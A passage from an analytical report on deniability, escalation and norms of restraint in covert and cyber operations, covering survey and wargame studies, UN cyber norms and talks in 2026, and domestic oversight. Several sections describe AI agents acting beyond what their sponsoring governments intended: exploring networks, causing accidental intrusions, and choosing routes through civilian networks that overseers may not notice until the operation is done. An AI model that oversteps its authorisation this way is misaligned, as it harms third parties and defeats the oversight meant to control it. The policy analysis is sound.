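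Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this. They reply that real conflicts also have a top rung, and that the cadets' choices were far from random. For attacks by the group that Iran sponsored, they compare the actual responses with what random choice would have produced:

| Attack by the sponsored group | Milder response | Proportional response | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, cadets' choices | 16% | 30% | 54% |
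| Cyberattack, random choice | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed attack, cadets' choices | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed attack, random choice | 57% | 14% | 29% |

Among the cadets, escalation was 45 percentage points more common after the cyberattack than after the armed attack. If they had chosen at random, the difference would have been 14 points.

This rules out random choice, which was unlikely anyway. A more serious possibility is that the cadets wanted the same response whatever the attack. If every cadet always favoured an armed strike on the insurgents, that response would count as proportional after an armed attack and as escalation after a cyberattack. The escalation rate would then rise from zero to 100 per cent even though no cadet had reacted to deniability.

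The cadets adjusted their responses to the type of attack, mostly by answering in kind. Only 12 per cent answered an armed attack with a cyber operation. In Sukin and Hedgecock's regressions, that share was about 32 points higher after a cyberattack, while the share choosing any military response was only about six points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, these estimates imply that armed responses were roughly 27 points less common after a cyberattack than after an armed attack. About a third of cadets still answered a cyberattack with armed force, which counts as escalation.

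The result on intensity is therefore firmer than the result on likelihood. A sponsor that used a proxy faced a much smaller risk of an armed strike on its own territory, and this holds however one scores escalation. The result on likelihood mostly means that people often answer a mild attack with something harsher. That matters to a sponsor that expects retaliation no harsher than its own attack, but it doesn't make a deniable attack riskier for the sponsor than an open one.

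### What a denial adds

The cadets' scenario included no explicit denial. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested one that contradicts the evidence. In their main experiment, 954 Americans read that ships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Some then read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and the others read that it had denied involvement.

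The denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Support for air strikes and support for war each fell by about a fifth. When Bloch and McManus replaced Iran with Qatar, which is on better terms with the United States, the effect was about 50 percent larger. In a third version, they gave much stronger evidence against Iran, including satellite images and reports from several governments. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and did not meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

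Even an implausible denial therefore seems to help, but denial works best where some doubt remains. Bloch and McManus estimate that doubt about Iran's guilt accounted for about 32 per cent of the denial's effect in the main experiment, less worry about America's reputation for 22 per cent, and a weaker sense of insult for 10 per cent. The worry about reputation fell even when the evidence was overwhelming, which supports the idea that denying an act makes it less of an open challenge.

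Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *Does plausible deniability work?*, found no such effect. In their scenario, an explosion hits a NATO base, and Russia either claims or denies responsibility. Denial did not significantly change American support for an air strike or war. The two results may be compatible, because few people want to attack a nuclear power whether or not it admits what it did. Bloch and McManus expect denials to matter less when the attacker is strong enough to deter escalation in other ways.

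Doubt can also come from the attack itself. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, an earlier study of the American public, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied an attack's method, its damage, how soon the government discovered it and how sure the government was of the culprit. Late discovery and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation more than the attack's method or damage did, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. This suggests that cyberattacks provoke less anger partly because they tend to be discovered late and without a clear culprit, and that a secret bombing would provoke less anger for the same reasons.

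*Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that less certain attribution reduced support for retaliation, but that people gave the benefit of the doubt to rivals less often than to allies. States with bad reputations, which often have the most to deny, therefore get less protection from ambiguity.

### The cyber firebreak

Scholars of nuclear war call the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading. Some now see a similar gap between cyber operations and armed force. If it exists, states may attack each other's computers for years without using armed force.

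Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. A briefing by Schneider, published by the American research company NSI (2018), describes a survey of this kind. Participants read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant that caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout, and said whether they supported retaliatory air strikes. Because the same harm appears with each kind of weapon, the survey can separate people's reaction to the weapon from their reaction to the harm.

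Americans were also less willing to retaliate for a real cyber operation than for a hypothetical physical break-in. In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had spied on American government agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to respond with a cyber or physical attack. When the survey described a Russian-sponsored physical break-in in which thieves took large amounts of personal data, more than two thirds wanted to do so.

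A third of the cadets crossed the firebreak, which suggests that it does not always hold. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that people prefer to respond in kind but will not always do so. But the cyberattack in their scenario caused casualties, which hardly any real one has done. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favour responding to cyberattacks in kind but become more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage increase. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched invented television reports of attacks, and only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation.

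Hedgecock and Sukin, by contrast, found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. The scenarios may explain the difference, since a survey that compares a serious attack with a very serious one could miss a lower threshold. On balance, the firebreak seems real for theft and disruption but doubtful once a cyberattack kills people.

### What players do in wargames

Surveys of this kind measure how people respond to an attack, but wargames can also show how deniability affects the attacker. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 115 teams (580 players) each act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and takes control of it. In the second, the neighbour invades and prepares its nuclear weapons. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could cut the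 neighbour off from its nuclear forces, some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them, and the rest were in both situations or neither.

Fear of the neighbour's cyber weapon mostly made players careful. No team that faced the weapon without having one used nuclear weapons, and in the second scenario 48 per cent of the players in those teams said the threat had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Having the cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 21 per cent of the teams that had it but did not face one used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of the teams that both had one and faced one, and no other team did.

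Between 82 and 92 per cent of the teams with the cyber weapon used it in the second scenario. Many players called it a "less escalatory option" because they thought it was less visible than an air strike and harder to trace. Yet 19 teams planned to combine it with attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. A government that lost contact with its missiles while they were being bombed would probably not have seen the attack as restrained. Deniability can therefore be dangerous even if it calms the victim, because it can lead the attacker to underestimate the risk.

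The weapon's power is deliberately exaggerated in the game, and teams played against a script, so the results don't show how the neighbour would have reacted. Schneider and colleagues were surprised by how much players trusted the weapon, because they had described it with the same warnings about uncertainty as the neighbour's weapon. About 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans.

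*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on a game in which players choose an action, hear any threats from their rivals, and can then change their choice. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were about as likely to stop a cyber operation as an armed attack. But players threatened retaliation much less often when they expected a cyber operation, as if they thought such attacks were inevitable. Habit may therefore partly explain the firebreak between cyberattacks and armed responses. If governments began to threaten retaliation for cyberattacks and carry out their threats, armed responses could become more common than the past suggests.

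### Why surveys, games and history disagree

The historical record shows less escalation than either the surveys or the wargames. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) describe how pessimists about cyber conflict point to attacks on hospitals, power grids and elections, each of which crossed a line that earlier attackers had respected. Optimists answer that no state had yet responded to a cyberattack with armed force. Healey and Jervis think both could be right at different times, because cyber operations may let states compete without fighting when relations are fairly calm but make an acute crisis worse.

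The record that optimists cite is made up of operations that attackers expected to get away with. Suppose states consider 100 cyber operations, 20 of which would provoke an armed response. If they recognise and drop 18 of those 20, they carry out 82 operations, and two lead to fighting. The record then shows a risk of about 2 per cent, while a survey asking about all 100 would show 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the lower one holds only while attackers remain good at judging what their victims will tolerate. The record can also miss retaliation that governments keep secret.

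Surveys have the opposite weakness. Researchers can ask about lethal cyberattacks that have never happened, but participants risk nothing by choosing an air strike and usually have no colleagues to talk them out of it. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, one player reported that his team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Wargames capture such arguments, but hypothetical stakes may still make players bolder than ministers, and each team is only one observation. Because people in surveys and wargames risk nothing by being aggressive, their restraint is rather good evidence that a government would hold back, while their attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack.

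### Speed

The best-known argument that AI will lead to escalation is about speed. In *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022), which Sukin and Hedgecock cite, James Johnson argues that new technology shortens the time leaders have to decide, leaving them less room to de-escalate. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not realise that its rival will see the act as crossing a line. *Algorithmic Stability*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes a related fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous systems react to each other before people can step in.

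Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) explored this in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, using a wargame for RAND, an American research organisation. They concluded that the speed of machine decisions could lead to inadvertent escalation, as could differences in how machines and people understand a situation, and they recommended wargaming more scenarios. A wargame can show how such a war might start, but not how likely it is or whether people in the same position would have done better.

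Schneider and colleagues offer some evidence that governments might choose to automate. Some teams planned to let machines launch nuclear weapons, or to let lower-ranking commanders decide, so that they could retaliate if the neighbour cut their communications. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful cyberattack on the command network. However, these players were responding to a vulnerability, and the game did not test AI or fast decisions.

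The argument that AI's speed leads to escalation is weak for most covert action. An AI agent may break into a network within hours, but the victim can take longer to respond. France took four weeks to blame Iran for the attack on its supermarkets, and doubt about the culprit is a reason to wait. Speed becomes dangerous if the victim has automated its response, or fears that it will lose the ability to respond if it waits.

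Even if people make the final decision, they may trust a machine's recommendation too readily, which is known as automation bias. Samotin (2026), who studied this with 236 West Point cadets, notes that there is still little evidence on how militaries use AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a discussion in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that the bias may fade as people get used to AI systems.

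### Scale

AI could also raise the risk of escalation by enabling more attacks. Suppose each deniable attack has a one in a thousand chance of provoking an armed response. The chance of at least one such response in a year would be about 5 per cent with 50 attacks and about 63 per cent with 1,000, even though the risk from each attack is the same.

This assumes that each attack is a separate gamble, which is doubtful. Victims may get used to frequent attacks, like the players who seldom threatened retaliation for cyber operations, or they may lose patience and retaliate for the whole series at once. Leal and Musgrave found that support for escalation grows with the harm done by a single attack. None of the experiments described here tests whether a hundred small attacks anger people as much as one large one, though this would be fairly easy to study.

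### Unreadable intent

Spying on a network and sabotaging it may both start with a break-in. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake a rival's espionage for an attack meant to disarm it. He is especially worried about this happening during a conventional war, when such a fear would be most believable.

AI could add to the confusion, because an agent may explore parts of a network that don't interest the government that sent it. The victim would then infer the government's intentions from choices the government never made. Wong and colleagues similarly point out that deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people, and now also depends on people and machines understanding each other.

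The points above are arguments rather than findings. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, players were mostly cautious when they learned that their nuclear command was vulnerable, which is somewhat reassuring. But they knew what the neighbour's weapon could do and that the neighbour had not yet used it. A better test would show players an intruder in their network without explaining its purpose, and tell only some of them that it was an AI agent.

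### Accidental damage

An agent might also accidentally start an escalation by causing damage that its sponsor never wanted. The AI companies' accidental intrusions in 2026 led to complaints and investigations rather than retaliation, but no rival state was responsible for them, and nobody died.

Cyberattacks were already harming unintended victims before AI agents. Western governments responded to the NotPetya malware of 2017 with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. If states continue to refrain from military retaliation when no one is killed, most accidents involving AI agents should lead to similar responses. The serious risk is that an agent shuts down a hospital or a chemical plant and kills people. The public in the victim state would then demand retaliation while the sponsor was still working out what its agent had done.

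It is unclear whether a claim of accident would help at that point. Bloch and McManus found that a denial made Americans feel less insulted in two of their three experiments, so an apology might have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have tested this for an AI accident.

### Room to hold back

Sending machines instead of people can also prevent escalation, and there is better evidence for this than for most of the dangers. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

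Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. In each game a fictional state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and the team had half an hour to plan a response. Four teams lost an unarmed drone, and none of them recommended military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and similar measures. The other three teams lost a similar plane with its crew of four, and all three recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams choosing strikes would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

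The loss of a drone is also easier to hide. Lin-Greenberg said in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that if the American spy plane shot down over the Soviet Union in 1960 had been a drone, neither side would have said anything. Instead, the Soviet Union captured the pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. The loss of an AI agent is even easier to hide, because it leaves no wreckage and the agent's owner can run another copy.

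Deniable tools can also help a leader who wants a limited response. After Iran shot down an American naval drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. Trump said it made "a big, big difference" that nobody had been on board. Only 12 per cent of the cadets in Sukin and Hedgecock's study chose a cyber operation after an armed attack, but that attack had caused casualties. A quiet cyber response is probably easier to accept when the original attack destroyed only a machine.

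The drone evidence is about how states react to losing their own drones, but the target of an AI attack may lose much more. If a government's hospitals stop working, it will not be calmed by the fact that the attacker risked none of its own people. Drones also still have human operators, and Lin-Greenberg regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

He also warns of moral hazard, because leaders who expect little retaliation use force more often. In 2025 Russia repeatedly flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three crewed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. Both sides could treat the drones as expendable, which kept the incidents small but also gave Russia little reason to stop.

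## Whether AI weakens norms of restraint

In 2025, Russia and NATO behaved roughly as if they had agreed that NATO may shoot down a stray drone but should spare a crewed aircraft, though they have no such written agreement. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018), following earlier scholars, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm of restraint discourages states from doing something they could do and might gain from.

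Some norms of restraint are legal rules, such as the UN Charter's ban on force, and a state that breaks one owes its victim reparation. Governments have also agreed on written but non-binding political norms, and a state that breaks one loses only reputation and goodwill. Unspoken limits, like the Yalu River in the Korean War, exist only in how states behave, and rivals can easily disagree about where they lie.

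### The ban on intervention

Much covert action involves no armed force, so the most relevant legal rule is usually the ban on intervening in other states' affairs. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case of 1986 that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence choices that a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. The court called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention but did not define it. *Revisiting Coercion* (2023), a blog post by the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, points out that scholars and states have not agreed on a definition since.

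Milanovic's *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* describes two kinds of coercion. The first is extortion, in which a state threatens or inflicts harm to extract a concession, for example by blacking out a rival's capital until the rival leaves an alliance. The second is control, in which a state deprives the victim of the ability to make its own sovereign choices, possibly without demanding anything, as when it secretly changes the vote count in a rival's election.

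Russia's operation against the 2016 American election fits neither model well. Russia made no public demand, and nobody has shown that the operation altered the vote count. *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* therefore finds that coercion may be missing. Wheatley (2021), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-Intervention Principle*, calls the result a legal grey zone in which foreign powers seem able to act with impunity. Some scholars think the court was wrong to require coercion at all.

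AI has so far helped propagandists most by disguising who they are and increasing how much they produce, and this is where the rule against coercive intervention in other states' affairs is least clear. If a state uses a thousand fake citizens to argue with real ones, the real ones are still free to decide, at least on the usual understanding of coercion. If states do much more of this, it will be hard to say that they are abandoning the rule, because they never agreed that it covered such operations.

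### The UN's norms for cyberspace

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel but not Iran or North Korea, agreed on eleven political norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Two of them are that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, and should not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams. The General Assembly later called by consensus on all UN members to be guided by the report.

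Under the best-known norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", such as power, water and hospitals, or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. The norm applies only to operations that already breach the state's obligations under international law, so it mostly repeats the law. It also does not stop a state from breaking into a power company to look around, as long as everything keeps working. If a government's AI agent goes too far, the government could cite the word "intentionally" in its defence, although the clause about impairing services arguably doesn't require intent.

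There is also no agreed list of critical infrastructure. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which a later group wrote to explain the norms, leaves each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. The report's examples include energy, health care and commercial services, so France could reasonably claim that supermarket refrigerators qualify.

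Under the norm on attribution, a victim should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the damage. The 2015 experts added that governments should substantiate their accusations, and that an attack's origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame that country. The 2021 report encourages the victim and the suspected state to consult each other. None of this obliges an accuser to publish its evidence, and nobody has defined how much evidence is enough. If AI makes code and language less reliable as clues, an honest accuser will need more evidence of other kinds, and the accused can cite the norm against any accuser that withholds some of its evidence.

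### The UN talks in late 2026

In 2026 a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, took over discussion of these norms from a series of temporary groups. According to *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, two of those groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms between 2018 and 2021 and accepted that states could develop more. However, the list still has eleven norms.

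The Global Mechanism's first session, in March, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Members adopted an agenda in July. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the body works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and that it has inherited a long-running dispute between states that want binding obligations and states that want to apply the existing norms first. Russia pressed for binding agreements again in July, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information security association NAIIS. States have also kept out many experts. A single objection, with no reason given, is enough to exclude an organisation,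 and 50 of the first 92 applicants received one.

The Global Mechanism discusses AI mainly as a threat. The working group before it had no mandate to deal with AI, though its 2025 final report mentioned the need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank. At a meeting in July 2026, several governments said AI could speed up the search for weaknesses and help attackers with few resources. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of that meeting, also records complaints about states using proxies for plausible deniability. CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that Access Now, a digital rights group, asked members to take up the security risks of AI.

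None of the eleven norms mentions AI, and members of the Global Mechanism have not agreed on when a state should answer for what its AI agents do. Some delegations did not want to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI governance. Egriselda López of El Salvador, the ambassador who chairs the Global Mechanism, also co-chairs those talks, which may help to connect the two. A detailed discussion is most likely in a group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure. The Global Mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

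### Whether secrecy protects a rule

A state that hides a breach at least does not claim a right to commit it. In the Nicaragua case, the court reasoned that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to a rule's exceptions confirms the rule rather than weakening it. Denial can confirm a rule in a similar way. If American officials hid their interventions because they feared openly breaking the law, as Poznansky argues, they must have thought that other governments took the law seriously.

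Carnegie and Carson argue that a government can sometimes protect a rule by hiding another state's breach. Most scholars expect exposure to help, because it lets others punish the offender and reassures states that obey. Carnegie and Carson describe two ways exposure can do harm. In the pessimism mechanism, a state learns that breaches are common and so expects less disgrace for committing one itself. In the threat mechanism, a state learns of a particular breach that endangers it, such as a neighbour's nuclear programme, and breaks the rule in self-defence.

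In July 1969, for example, Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the United States might at least keep Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming "an established international fact". Publicity was unlikely to make Israel disarm, and it could have pushed Arab governments to seek weapons of their own.

In Carnegie and Carson's formal model, an enforcer learns of a breach and must either publish or hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enforcer gains 10 for each of two states that obey and loses 1 if it hides a breach. If it publishes and the offender gives in, both states obey and the enforcer gets 20. If it publishes and the offender persists, the neighbour stops obeying too and the enforcer gets nothing. If it hides the breach, the neighbour keeps obeying and the enforcer gets 9. In the model the enforcer knows whether the offender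 will give in, but a real government has to guess. With these numbers, it should hide the breach if it thinks the chance that the offender will give in is below 45 per cent. If the neighbour would obey regardless, publishing is always better, because the enforcer then gets at least 10.

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument against declassified American records on nuclear proliferation. They found that the United States hid violations when its leaders thought a programme was irreversible and likely to spur others, and otherwise shared what it knew. They also acknowledge that states that suspect the enforcer of hiding breaches lose confidence even in a clean record.

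Critics of secrecy assume that a rule survives only while states expect each other to follow it. They add that serious breaches usually become known anyway, and that when a known breach goes unpunished, other states conclude that they can ignore the rule too. Their strongest example is attacks on electricity supplies. In December 2015, the month in which the General Assembly endorsed the new norms, Russian hackers cut off power to part of Ukraine, and they did it again a year later. American prosecutors did not bring charges until 2020. By then, governments considering such an attack had some reason to expect little punishment.

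The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the pessimism mechanism describes how known breaches do damage. Carnegie and Carson note that publicity will have no meaningful effect on states that already assume breaches are common. Hiding a breach can therefore protect a rule only while few people know about it. Such secrecy was often possible with nuclear programmes, which only a few intelligence services could watch closely. It is much harder with cyber operations, which security companies, journalists and volunteers expose without asking any government. Once a breach is exposed, the critics seem to be right that the victim's silence does harm, because it leaves the breach known and unpunished. The sponsor's denial is less harmful, because the sponsor still avoids claiming a right to do what it did.

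### Does AI weaken restraint?

Those who argue that AI weakens restraint usually say that it makes operations cheaper, so states carry out more of them, and that it enables more states and groups to attack. They also say that victims find it harder to establish who is responsible, so fewer attackers face consequences. In their view, everyone then gets used to the attacks, and what they tolerate becomes accepted practice.

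There is good evidence that AI reduces the effort operations require. Vapor Panda's agents entered commands dozens of times faster than people can, and DC Weekly more than doubled its output. The trend began before AI. Warner argued in 2019 that cyberspace was already loosening the limits on the size of covert action, and he expected many more countries to adopt it unless victims found ways to stop it.

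It is less certain that states will do more of what the norms forbid. Suppose a state carries out 100 cyber operations a year, two of which damage critical infrastructure. With AI it carries out 1,000, ten of which do. The number of breaches has risen fivefold, but the proportion has halved, and most of the growth may be spying, which the UN norms on infrastructure do not restrict. Other governments could see this as more restraint or less, depending on whether they notice the proportion of harmful operations or the news reports of attacks. If intrusions grew steadily over several years with no rise in sabotage, that would count against the claim that states will commit more breaches. Counts of detected attacks are a poor test either way, because detection is changing too.

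The second step, that more states and groups will be able to attack, is also plausible. Britain's cyber security agency expects it, and governments at the UN in July said much the same. But those able to attack a power grid may not do so. A state with fragile networks of its own has reason to want the norm to hold, unlike one with a grievance and little to lose. Criminal groups never agreed to the norm at all. How new cyber powers behave in their first serious dispute would be useful evidence. If they spy on each other's infrastructure but leave it running, the norm will have survived the increase in the number of states able to break it.

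The evidence that AI makes attackers harder to identify is mixed. AI has weakened several of the clues that link an intrusion to a known group, but careless operators and AI providers have supplied new ones. A larger problem with this step is that restraint often fails after investigators have found the culprit. That happened with Shahid Kaveh, and better evidence would not have prevented it. The step would look stronger if governments could confidently attribute a smaller share of serious attacks over several years, particularly if attackers became bolder where that share fell most.

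The last step is wrong because states can tolerate a practice without accepting it. A practice becomes customary international law only if states generally follow it and accept it as law. In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that silence can be evidence of acceptance, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that does not know which state attacked it can hardly object to that state's conduct. So if AI makes operations harder to trace, silence about them becomes even weaker evidence of acceptance.

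Political norms and unspoken limits can weaken even if no state claims a right to breach them. Healey's remark to Newsweek about cyber operations becoming normal and Britain's open admission that it conducts them suggest that this is happening to some extent. But states can accept cyber operations in general and still object to attacks on power stations, just as they can accept armies and still have rules about prisoners. In November 2026 France condemned the attack on its supermarkets and Iran denied it, so neither treated it as normal. It would be much more worrying if a state openly defended disabling civilian services in peacetime, or if victims stopped protesting.

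There is a moderate case that AI strains norms of restraint, but only a weak one that it has already broken any particular norm. Unspoken limits seem most at risk, because rivals learn them only from each other's behaviour, and an AI agent may not behave as its government intended. The ban on intervention is least at risk, though partly because so much covert action already falls outside it.

### Restraint inside the state

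A government may also hold back because its own law requires someone to approve an operation and report it to someone else. American law requires a written presidential finding, which may not authorise a breach of the Constitution or a federal statute. This prohibition does not mention international law. The law also bars covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, a limit that matters more when synthetic media made for foreigners can reach Americans within minutes.

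The president normally has to report a finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the eight leaders of the two committees and of both parties in each chamber. He must also report any significant change to an operation. The committees cannot veto an operation, but they can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund it.

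The exclusion for traditional military activities exempts many secret cyber operations from these rules. The Pentagon must still notify the congressional defence committees of sensitive ones, generally within 48 hours afterwards. This is real oversight, but an AI agent can do a great deal before the committees learn of it.

AI agents fit awkwardly into both systems, because approval depends on someone being able to describe the operation in advance. A finding might authorise disrupting a foreign weapons programme, and an agent might decide on its own that the best way to do so is through a civilian supplier's network. It is unclear whether the president would have to report this as a significant change or could treat it as a detail of execution, and officials may not notice the decision until the agent has finished.

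In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that government secrecy and the opacity of AI compound each other. Secrecy hides national security decisions from the public, and often from courts and most legislators, so a few insiders, such as agency lawyers, inspectors general and committee members, are supposed to check those decisions on everyone else's behalf. If the decisions depend on AI systems whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, the insiders can't properly scrutinize them either. Journalists and independent researchers, who might otherwise catch errors, cannot test a classified system.

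This argument is persuasive for a system that recommends targets or judges who carried out an attack, where an overseer needs to know why the machine gave its answer. It is less persuasive for an agent that logs every step. Officials in Iran–Contra hid their actions without opaque software, by shredding documents and lying to Congress. An overseer with a complete log and competent staff might learn more about an agent's operation than earlier committees learned about the CIA's. But a log is better at showing what an agent did than why, as Anthropic found when it had to revise its own account. A committee with a handful of cleared staff would also struggle to read even a small part of such a log.

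The 2021 United Nations report encourages states to subject any of their own operations that might affect critical infrastructure abroad to "comprehensive review and oversight". Few governments publish enough to show whether they do. Domestic oversight may therefore restrain some countries but not their rivals.

### Proposed remedies

The most modest proposal is for governments to know whom to call in a serious incident. The experts of 2015 recommended a directory of contacts, which now exists, and EU Cyber Direct thinks that turning it into a working crisis tool is one of the Global Mechanism's more realistic goals. Russia also wants a better directory. If an intruder were an AI agent, the victim could ask the other state whether the agent belonged to it, and the sponsor could switch it off. This is a little easier under the 2021 report, which clarifies that acknowledging such a message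 does not mean accepting its contents.

The objection to hotlines is that the sponsor of a covert operation would have to confess or lie. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel set up for cyber incidents to warn Moscow about interfering in the election, but the stolen emails kept appearing. Hotlines should work better for real accidents and for attacks routed through a third country.

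Governments could also agree to keep complete logs of what their AI agents do. They might deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each log with a neutral body, so that any later change could be detected. This would make it easier for a state to prove that an incident was an accident. But the logs would not reveal agents that a state never logged. A log of an unlawful operation is also evidence against the state that keeps it, so the governments with the most to hide have the least reason to agree. Keeping logs for domestic overseers seems more realistic than keeping them for rivals.

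A joint attribution body would take the job of naming culprits away from governments with a stake in the outcome. In 2017 researchers at RAND proposed an independent international consortium of technical experts and academics, without formal state membership so that no government could block its findings. But intelligence services would rarely share intercepted messages with such a body, and without them it could often identify a group but not the government behind it. Carnegie and Carson's argument implies another drawback, that an impartial body could not keep quiet when publicity would do harm, though they also suggest that a monitor with less discretion may reassure states that nobody is hiding breaches from them. On attribution, the 2021 report recommends only that states exchange their practices.

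Finally, more than 50 states, though not Russia or China, had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by the end of 2024. Among other things, they pledged to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber norms, including on accountability and confidence building. Like the cyber norms, such declarations are voluntary and very hard to verify. They also concern armed forces, whereas intelligence services and contractors often carry out covert action, and a government can leave them out of a military declaration without breaking it.
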